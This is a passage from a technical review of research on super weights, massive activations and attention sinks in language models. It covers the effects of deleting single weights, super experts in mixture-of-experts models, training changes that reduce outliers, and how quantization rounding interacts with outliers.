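Deleting the super weight shows that the finished model relies on it, but other weights might be able to replace it. An independent researcher tested this and posted the results on the forum LessWrong as *superweight damage repair in olmo 1b utilizing a single row*. The researcher first zeroed one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, in row 1764 and column 1710 of layer 1's down projection. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", which it kept repeating.

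The researcher then froze the whole model and added a trainable patch to row 1764, with one adjustable number for each of the row's 8,192 entries. Training adjusted the patch to bring the damaged model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. It used 2 percent of a standard set of Wikipedia articles and took only 400 steps. The patch removed about 93 percent of the added loss, lowering perplexity to 25.2, and the model completed the Tokyo prompt correctly.

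The repair depended on many small changes, not simply on restoring the missing weight. Keeping only the 16 largest entries of the patch made the model much worse again. The patch also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 to the original row, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This low similarity does not rule out that the deleted entry regained part of its value, because changes elsewhere in a long patch also reduce the similarity.

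There is a simple reason why many different patches could work. If the model mainly needs coordinate 1764 to have a particular value at the first token, the patch only has to supply the missing amount:

Σ_k Δ_k x_k ≈ W_1764,1710 · x_1710

Here Δ_k is the change to entry k of the row, and W_1764,1710 is the deleted weight's original value. This is one condition on 8,192 adjustable weights, so it has countless solutions. One might increase OLMo-1B's other super weight, which is in the same row at column 8041 and was still intact. If that weight's input is also very large, a modest increase could replace much of the lost activation.

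The deleted weight is unlikely to have had a specialized role, such as handling marine vocabulary. The researcher also suspected that role because the damaged model kept producing words such as "ocean" and "marina", but the model failed to name the capital of Canada, and its perplexity on general text rose more than a hundredfold.

The 93 percent may overstate how well the model recovered in general, because it comes from a single small experiment that used similar text for training and testing. The repair also needed the intact model as a teacher. The patch could write only to coordinate 1764, so the experiment did not test whether a different coordinate could have replaced it. Still, the result suggests that the model depends more on the value in that coordinate than on the particular weight that normally produces it.

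Freezing the super weight would not be enough to preserve its effect if the model keeps learning. The massive activation is a sum over the whole row, so changes to other entries could cancel it, just as they could replace it in OLMo-1B. Changes to the gate and up projections could also shrink the large input that the super weight multiplies.

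## Do all language models have such weights?

Yu and colleagues listed super weights for nine models from four families. Later studies of other models report results ranging from complete collapse to no effect. The studies searched for the weights in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Five collapses and five null results

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on ten models. For five, they used coordinates that they credit to Yu and colleagues, who find the weights by looking for activation spikes. For the other five, they ranked weights by size and zeroed the two largest in the down projections.

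| Model | Weights zeroed | Basis for the choice | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Published | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published | 8.08 | Too large to represent | 80.3% | 25.6% |
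| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Published | 7.44 | Too large to represent | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Size | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Size | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Size | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The intact models have higher perplexities here than in the earlier tables, probably because this study measures perplexity per word instead of per token, so only the changes in perplexity are informative.

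Zeroing the published coordinates ruined text prediction in all five models. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered 60.5 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Here too, the multiple-choice score did not reflect most of the damage.

According to the paper's abstract, results from the other five models show that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The experiment shows only that these models can do without their two largest down-projection weights, which is true of nearly any two weights in a language model. It cannot support the abstract's conclusion, because nobody had established that the deleted weights were super weights. The paper's appendix has a more careful conclusion, that a large size is not enough to identify a super weight.

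The OLMo rows are also in some doubt. The results table lists both pairs of weights as coming from the published coordinates, but the methods section describes selecting the weights by size for these two models. If the methods section is right, ranking by size works in OLMo but not in the other models.

### Size leaves out the input

Deleting a weight W changes its output by −W·x, so a search based only on W ignores the input x. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but zeroing them had no effect. Presumably their inputs were ordinary, like those of the 7,000 large weights that could be removed from Llama-7B with little effect.

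*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five unaffected models. The paper is mainly about a different type of model, but an appendix uses activation spikes to identify four candidates in layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B. All four are in column 1417 of the down projection, so they multiply the same large input and write the results to four different coordinates. With these weights set to zero, the model responded to the equation 3x + 7 = 25 by repeating fragments of words. Zeroing random weights instead left its correct solution unchanged.

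This evidence is thin because the appendix shows only one answer and gives no perplexity. The researchers also deleted all four weights together, so deleting only one might not cause the collapse. But the result would be hard to explain if Llama-3.2-1B had no critical weights, and it suggests that ranking by size missed them.

Llama-3.2-3B probably has a similar weakness. It collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, so the weights that produce those activations must matter, at least collectively. Those weights are evidently not the two largest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the size test does not show whether they have such weights.

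The same appendix may fill a gap in the original directory, which lists no super weight for coordinate 1415 of Llama-2-7B, one of the model's two coordinates with massive activations. Su and colleagues also searched LLaVA-V1.5-7B, an image-and-text model whose language part descends from Llama-2-7B. They found one candidate in row 1415 and one in row 2533, both in column 7890. The massive activation in coordinate 1415 therefore probably also comes mainly from one weight.

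### Comparing a weight with its column

A weight's size is more useful when compared only with other weights in the same column of the down projection, which all multiply the same input. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) flag a column if its largest weight is at least 1,000 times its median weight. This rule recovered the published super weights of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the models.

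Suppose one column has a largest weight of 0.6 and a median of 0.0005, while another has a largest weight of 1.2 and a median of 0.02. The second column ranks higher by largest weight, but that weight is only 60 times the column's median, compared with 1,200 times in the first.

The median is probably low because the input is enormous. Any sizable weight in such a column would add a very large number to some coordinate of the residual stream, so training would tend to keep most of these weights near zero and leave only the few that write to the right coordinates. Column 7890 in Llama-2-7B has this pattern. If this explanation is right, the pattern is indirect evidence that a column's input is very large.

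The rule does not work for every model. Ren and colleagues also studied Mistral-7B, which has a published super weight, but they do not include it among the models whose coordinates the rule recovered. For models whose massive activations have no such peak in the weights, they added a second rule based on an estimate of how large each input will be. They did not delete the weights they flagged, so their method produces a short list of candidates that still need a deletion test.

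Searching for spikes also turns up false candidates, especially if researchers look at only one text. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, 58 positions produced the largest spikes at least once, but only nine did so every time. The set stopped changing after about 100 passages. These nine positions range from layer 1 to layer 12 of a 16-layer model, while both published super weights are in layer 1. A spike that appears in every text is therefore a better candidate, but it can still come from a weight the model can do without.

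### Super experts

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. It replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Some versions also have shared experts, which process every token. A single weight could still become critical in these models, because massive activations occur at only a few tokens, and a single expert that receives those tokens can produce them.

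Su and colleagues found such experts in every mixture-of-experts model they examined and named them super experts. A super expert must be in a layer where massive activations form. The largest output of its down projection must also exceed those of 99.5 percent of experts and be more than a tenth of the highest in the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts meet these conditions, with largest outputs of 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next expert.

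The researchers then made the models skip these experts whenever the router chose them. The table gives mathematics accuracy on GSM8K for the first three models and on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
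| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 37.8% | 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 1 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 57.3% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 97.6% | 4.0% |

Skipping the same number of random experts changed perplexity by at most 0.03 in any of the four models, even when the random experts came from the same layers.

These increases in perplexity are much smaller than those from deleting super weights in OLMo-1B or Mistral-7B. But a model can lose its reasoning ability completely even when its perplexity rises only moderately. Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1 went from solving 79 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 66 percent in the 2025 one to solving none. On MATH-500, it typically ended up repeating itself endlessly. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept nearly half of its accuracy on GSM8K when it answered directly, but when it reasoned at length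 first, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88 to 1.4 percent. MATH-500 is harder than GSM8K, but long answers also give a damaged model more opportunities to start repeating itself.

The result for DeepSeek-R1 needs some caution because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A random selection from the model's more than 15,000 experts will consist almost entirely of routed experts, each of which processes only a fraction of the tokens. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing shared experts, whether or not they create massive activations. As a partial check, the researchers also removed ten experts with extreme outputs from the last layer, including its shared expert, and the model did not start repeating itself. A stricter control would remove five shared experts from the middle layers that are not super experts.

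These last-layer experts are another example of large values that matter little, since removing them raised perplexity by only 0.01 in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which last-layer experts had extreme outputs also depended on the type of text, while the super experts were the same for English, Chinese, mathematics and code. The super experts were also the same in four versions of the model at different stages of training, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding for models trained to follow instructions.

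The mechanism resembles that of ordinary models but extends over several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the first token very high scores for the three super experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3, and each expert adds to the massive activation. Skipping all three removed the activation completely and reduced the share of later tokens' attention that went to the first token by about 90 percent. This supports the idea that the attention sinks in Llama-7B persisted after the super weight was deleted because part of the massive activation remained.

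### Single weights inside the experts

The three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B contain roughly 0.05 percent of the model's weights, but most of these weights may not matter. Su and colleagues applied the spike search to these experts and found one weight in each. All three are in row 940, so they write to the same coordinate. With only these three weights set to zero, the model began to solve an equation, then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" indefinitely.

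In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small test published on the blog of the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) independently identified the same three experts. The test covered several mixture-of-experts models, all of which had weights with a spike in both the input and the output. When Wesel zeroed these weights, only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text. Three others, including Moonlight, continued to write normally.

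Wesel first used the same single prompt as Yu and colleagues, about the company Apple. Some of the spikes disappeared in an average over 100 prompts on varied subjects. Averaging filters out weights that matter for only one prompt, but it can also hide a spike that occurs only in certain texts.

The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive one. In the models that kept working after the deletions, spikes remained in either the input or the output of a down projection, but never in both. The search selects a weight only if both spike, so it had no more weights to test. These models may have massive activations that several weights produce together, or that come from somewhere other than a down projection.

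Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is different because of how its developers balanced the work among experts. Training usually penalizes a router that overuses a few experts. Qwen3's developers applied this penalty across the whole batch of training text, while the other models' developers applied it to small parts of the batch. This gave Qwen3's router more freedom to specialize, which might let one expert take over a critical task. The explanation is untested, and the models differ in many other ways. Moonlight, for example, was trained with a different optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

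Su and colleagues disagree with Wesel about what the Qwen3 model does without these weights. Su and colleagues report that it keeps writing until it reaches the maximum length, and propose that super experts help the model determine where a text should end. Wesel found that at normal settings the damaged model often ended its message immediately, and therefore proposes that the weights suppress the end-of-message marker. The examples of nonsense come from a setting that makes word choice unusually random. Differences in the prompts and the exact versions of the model may explain the conflicting results. The disagreement gives reason to doubt both explanations, because a model that has lost an essential constant can fail in many ways.

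### Other tests of mixture-of-experts models

The damage from removing experts depends partly on what replaces them. When the router selects a removed expert, the layer can skip it or send the token to another expert. It can also rescale the remaining experts' outputs. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, compared these options in models that had lost a quarter or more of their experts. In two of the models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the wrong scale alone lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 8.5 points.

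They also found that a single super expert explains why one common pruning method fails on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The method removes the experts that the router uses least often. An expert that mainly processes the first token of each text would appear almost unused by this measure, even if the model depended on it heavily.

Researchers do not seem to have published comparable tests on the large open-weight models released in 2026. The largest model in these studies is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and the four models that Ali and colleagues tested have at most 16 billion parameters. Even closely related models can differ, as Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B do in their dependence on massive activations, so results from older models are a poor basis for predictions about the new ones.

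### Fragile weights near the output

A model without super weights may still depend heavily on a small set of weights. Datta and colleagues found such a set of roughly 1,500 weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, selected by the product of weight and gradient, and found others in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Masking these weights generally did much more damage on tests of programming, mathematics and common sense than masking the same number of weights with the most extreme sizes or the most extreme gradients.

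The researchers score each weight by −w·g. This is a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight changes the loss, because deletion changes the weight by −w. Removing the weights with the highest scores made the models collapse, and so did removing those with the most negative scores. The score evidently finds weights that matter, but by the formula only the first removal should raise the loss, and the second should reduce it. The formula is wrong about the second group because deletion is too large a step for a first-order estimate and because the deleted weights interact.

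Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, whatever the task. In Gemma3-12B, one late layer contained up to 6,665 of them, only about 0.003 percent of that layer's 224 million weights. Average sensitivity scores are typically higher in the early and middle layers, and only the most extreme individual scores are concentrated near the end.

Most super weights in the original directory are in the first few layers, where they create a value that the rest of the model uses. Weights near the end influence few later layers, but they affect the scores for the next token almost directly, and little computation remains to correct an error. Researchers also use different methods to find the two groups. The strongest super-weight candidates produce a spike in almost any text, while the late weights are found using −w·g, which depends on a gradient and therefore on the text and the correct answer.

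There is also no evidence that any single weight in these late groups is critical, because the experiments masked the weights together and the damage grew with their number. In principle, a group of 1,500 could include one early super weight that causes the collapse by itself. Repeating the test on only the late weights would rule this out.

Gemma3-12B provides some evidence against that possibility. Its performance hardly dropped when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, so removing a super weight that works by creating a massive activation should not destroy the model. Yet Datta and colleagues made the same model collapse by masking at most two weights in every million, or about 24,000. A developer who searched Gemma3-12B for activation spikes and found that removing the candidate weights was harmless would have missed these weights.

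## Why do outliers form, and can models be trained without them?

Removing a single weight makes some language models collapse but not others, so this weakness probably depends on how developers build and train them. Most research on its origin concerns massive activations rather than the weights that produce them. Three papers from 2026 examine how finished models produce these activations, and several others describe models trained to keep them small.

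### Attention sinks and softmax

One explanation for attention sinks, the tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever their meaning, starts with softmax, the function that converts matching scores into shares of attention. An attention block contains many heads, which work in parallel and compute their own scores. If a head gives token i the score s_i, that token's share is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

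The attention shares are all positive and sum to one, so a head that attends to opening brackets must attend to something else when the text has none. The first token is convenient because it contributes nearly the same vector every time, which means attending to it has almost no effect.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues count a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and 46 percent of its heads had sinks. The sinks seem to help heads concentrate on nearby words. When they trained the model only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13 percent, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. But the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470, so reducing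 sinks does not necessarily reduce massive activations.

### How a few coordinates become enormous

All three papers confirm that an early feed-forward block creates the massive activations and that the residual stream then preserves them. In seven released Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues also found that one or more late blocks cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction, by adding values of the opposite sign.

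The papers differ on what sets off the early block. According to Sun and colleagues, the block acts as an amplifier for one particular direction. Its gate and up projections both compute linear functions of the same input vector h, and the block multiplies the results. If SiLU, the gate's nonlinear function, leaves its input almost unchanged, every output coordinate is a quadratic function of h. In the coordinates with massive activations, one term dominates:

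y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

Here s is a vector of length 1, and λ_k is a large constant that depends only on the weights. Normalization fixes the length of h, so the output depends on how closely h aligns with s. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed ratios.

Almost any token points in this direction if it comes first. In each of the seven models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks before the amplifier transform it in the same way whatever follows. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

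Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption about SiLU on six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the gate's values at the first token before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 1. Llama-2-7B came close, with a similarity of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81. The figures were 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for Llama-2-7B, the model Sun and colleagues had analyzed in most detail.

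This objection may be weaker than it looks. The test covers thousands of neurons, but only a few of them produce the massive activation. SiLU leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost zero (5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03). A model can therefore fail the test overall even if the quadratic formula works for those few neurons. The alternative formula from Mao and colleagues relies on the same property of SiLU.

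Their formula starts from a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. Mao and colleagues prove that as the value x of one input coordinate grows, the block's output approaches

y ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is column j of the down projection, rescaled to length 1, and α_j is a constant computed from the weights. For coordinate 894, column 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared α_j. This is the column where Su and colleagues had found all four of their super-weight candidates for this model. In Llama-2-7B, the formula picks out two columns, and one of them, 7890, contains the published super weight. The formula thus links the massive activations to the same columns that researchers had found by looking for spikes.

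The block can produce massive activations even without meaningful text. Mao and colleagues fed it random numbers and found that moving the largest one into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. *TWEO* (2026) likewise argues, from experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, that extreme outliers are artifacts of training that do not depend on the data a model is processing.

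One result does not fit the claim that a single coordinate controls everything. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token with a range of values and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 89 percent for all values above about −2.5, including zero. It fell to 46 percent only at about −7.5 and below, and the massive activations disappeared at strongly negative values. In one of their examples, other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in this coordinate but produced no massive activations, so the first token must differ from them in some other way that also matters. Mao and colleagues also leave open why training selects one coordinate rather than another.

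### One layer or several?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the start of massive activations to one layer. It lists this layer for ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families, and analyzes Qwen3-4B most closely. In this layer, the normalization step before the feed-forward block has learned scaling factors that enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens'. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Removing that normalization step made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When the researchers removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still arose in the middle layers but faded in later ones.

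For some models, the location matches the other work. Sun and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both find the start in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, Shi and colleagues give layer 6, and for its instruction-tuned version layer 7, while Mao and colleagues find the start in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Further training rarely seems to move these features, so the gap more likely comes from the papers' different criteria. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward block with an output above 100, whereas Shi and colleagues look for a sudden jump in the size of the first token's vector.

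A single-layer explanation is also too simple for some models. Sun and colleagues found two contributing layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are in three successive layers.

### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax. They start from the nearly constant vector that the first token has after normalization, and Sun and colleagues agree that this vector supports sinks in released models. Each head computes the first token's key from this vector, so the key is nearly fixed too. The head then compares this key with each later token's query to obtain the attention score. In heads with sinks, most queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys.

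But models can also form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a model whose largest activation was 153, and 61 percent of its heads had sinks, more than in the standard model. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, and released models rely on them to some extent. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the experiment on coordinate 894 reduced attention to the first token from 89 to 46 percent. Even the lower figure overstates the remaining sink, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few tokens have few alternatives. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive 29 percent of the attention if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

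### When outliers appear during training

The gated feed-forward block explains how released models produce massive activations so abruptly, but it is not the underlying cause. When Sun and colleagues replaced it in their 7-billion-parameter model with an older design without a gate, the largest activation was still 3,369. The largest activation was 688 when they used a single linear layer instead, and 637 when the model had only attention layers. In these last two models, the values built up gradually over many layers.

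Training settings also had large effects. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.4. Doubling the amount of training text lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and perplexity to 9.5, so a better model does not require larger outliers.

Large individual weights can appear early in training. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) examined publicly released training checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small model. Ding fit a curve to the middle 80 percent of weight sizes and compared the largest weights with the curve's predictions.

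| Training step | Largest weight | Ratio to the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the curve predicts | – |
| 5,000 | About 1.0 | 9.8 |
| 143,000 (end) | 1.2 | 14.3 |

The outlier reached most of its final size within the first 3.5 percent of training. The rest of the distribution kept nearly the same shape, although typical weights grew by about a third. Ding found isolated large weights in all eight models with suitable data. In a typical layer, the largest weight was 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile. The most extreme layer was in OLMo-1-7B, where the largest weight was 107 times the 99th percentile.

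Ding calls these outliers super-weights but did not delete any of them. Many very large weights can be removed without harm, so the Pythia results show when an unusually large weight appeared but not when the model came to depend on it. Deleting that weight at successive checkpoints would show when the dependence began.

### Giving attention a way to do nothing

If sinks exist because softmax forces every head to attend to something, a model that can switch a head off should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let the model do this with a gate on each head's output. For a head output Y and the current token's normalized vector X, the gated output is

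Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. A gate near zero removes the head's contribution, whatever the head attends to.

The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is the mean of each layer's maximum.

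| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the vectors before attention blends them | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to values from 0.5 to 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

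The gate that cannot go below 0.5 hardly reduced outliers, which supports the idea that outliers substitute for switching heads off. The best version also raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8 percent, and the gates slowed the model by less than 2 percent. Adding the same 201 million parameters as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement in quality.

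Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors during training.

Adding gates to a finished model seems to work less well. Shi and colleagues added them while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to rely on its sinks. Its accuracy on MMLU was 49.5 percent, compared with 53.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

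Other researchers have modified softmax, for example by adding 1 to the denominator so that the shares can sum to less than one, or have replaced it with a sigmoid for each token. Qiu and colleagues describe these approaches as promising ways to reduce sinks.

### Changing normalization

Sun and colleagues tested several changes to normalization, along with gates, on their 7-billion-parameter model:

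| Change | Largest activation | Heads with sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Second normalization at each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Second normalization, with the first applied only to queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Function that limits each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate for each attention channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
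| Fixed gate for each attention channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |

A second normalization limits what a block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh, in the fourth row, replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate independently, so a large coordinate can no longer shrink the rest. These changes greatly reduced massive activations but left many sinks, while input-dependent gates reduced both. None of them raised perplexity.

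*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers are nevertheless useful. Because a very large coordinate shrinks the others during normalization, the model can use it to control the strength of a token's remaining features. The paper proposes multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor before normalization, so that a coordinate with an ordinary value and a large factor can have the same effect. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, this lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. It also turned part of the outlier into a weight, since the learned factor now produces some of the effect.

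### Changing the optimizer or the loss

Most developers have trained language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam adjusts each weight's step size separately, according to the recent size of its gradient. This makes individual coordinates special, because rotating the residual stream would leave the model's predictions unchanged but alter Adam's steps. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that large per-weight step sizes are crucial for outlier features to form. SOAP and Shampoo, two optimizers that account for relations between weights, reduced the outliers and trained faster than Adam. Removing standard normalization layers also reduced outliers, without slowing training. The paper tested its methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

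In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined three changes. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole. They gave each normalization step one learned scale instead of one per coordinate, and they added a learned matrix after the token embeddings to spread large values over many coordinates. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and rises with the number and size of extreme values. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 in standard models and 0.04 in theirs.

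The Muon optimizer alone was not enough to prevent outliers. In a comparison of smaller training runs, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) lists an excess kurtosis of 361 for a model trained only with Muon. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also concludes that Muon is insufficient without the other two changes.

The final model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using 2 percent more compute than usual. After rounding to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten tests, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. This comparison shows that the model withstands rounding better, but not whether it performs as well before rounding.

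*TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that penalizes extreme activations, without changing the architecture. The largest activation fell from over 10,000 to under 20. The model could then train entirely in 8-bit numbers, whereas ordinary 8-bit training collapsed. It trained 36 percent faster than a standard 16-bit model, with comparable performance.

### Does dependence on single weights fall too?

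No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model with and without one of these changes and then compares the damage from deleting individual weights. The changes could plausibly reduce that damage, because a super weight is important due to its enormous input. Small changes to the weights should matter less as well. If gates reduced the largest inputs to the down projection by a factor of 11, as they did the activations in the residual stream, the curvature of the weights those inputs multiply would fall by a factor of about 125, other things being equal.

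But the studies measured activations mainly in the residual stream, and small values there do not guarantee small inputs inside the feed-forward blocks. A very large input can still multiply very small weights, and those weights would remain sensitive to a step of fixed size.

The model could also come to depend on other parameters instead. In a model with learned factors before normalization, one large factor affects every token, so deleting it might do as much harm as deleting a super weight. Gemma3-12B already depends more on other weights than on its massive activations.

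The closest existing evidence comes from Moonlight, a model trained with Muon that still produced normal text after Wesel deleted its candidate weights. But two other models in the same test did too, so Muon may not be the reason. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in the optimizer or the gates, search both for spikes, and measure the damage from deleting the strongest candidates and from changing them slightly.

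## What does quantization show about changing every weight a little?

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, rather than changing one weight a lot as deletion does. Developers use it to shrink models. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 cuts the memory for weights to about a quarter, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so almost every weight has to be rounded. Many researchers have measured how much damage this rounding does, and their results are probably the largest body of evidence on how language models respond to small changes in all their weights.

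### Rounding to the nearest level

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a weight matrix into blocks and gives each block its own set of evenly spaced levels. With N bits, a common choice for the distance between levels, called the step, is

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Each weight then moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. With 4 bits, the denominator is 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, the step is about 0.014 and no weight moves by more than 0.007. Adding a single weight of 1.0 to the block raises the step to about 0.14, and every weight below about 0.07 becomes zero:

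| Original weight | Stored value without the outlier | Stored value with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the outlier) | – | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.143 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 | 0 |
| −0.03 | −0.029 | 0 |

Quantization does not change the outlier, because the largest weight in a block always falls exactly on a level. Instead, the outlier causes larger rounding errors in the other weights in its block. An outlier can therefore ruin a quantized model without being sensitive itself, and a super weight that is the largest in its block may not change.

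Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and this limit is the same for every weight in a block. Blocks with larger weights have larger steps, so across the whole model the limit scales roughly with the size of the weights. With this formula, the limit is 0.4 percent of the largest weight in the block at 8 bits, 7 percent at 4 bits, 17 percent at 3 bits and 50 percent at 2 bits.

### One large activation coarsens the rest

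Activations have the same problem when a model stores them in few bits. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues studied, the most common outlier feature had a median magnitude of 58, while ordinary values stayed within about 3.5 of zero. If 58 is the largest magnitude in a matrix, the 8-bit step is 0.46, and the ordinary values fall on only 17 of the 255 levels. Rounding changes an outlier of that size by less than half a percent but turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into zero. The coarse step is therefore a more likely cause of the damage than the "tiny errors" in outlier features that the researchers blamed.

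Simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised this model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size rounded the same way. Giving every row and column its own rounding step lowered perplexity only to 16.48. The full method, LLM.int8(), also finds each coordinate in which some activation exceeds 6. It multiplies those coordinates by their weights in 16 bits, handles the rest in 8 bits, and adds the two results. This returned perplexity to 12.45, with only about 0.1 percent of coordinates kept in 16 bits.

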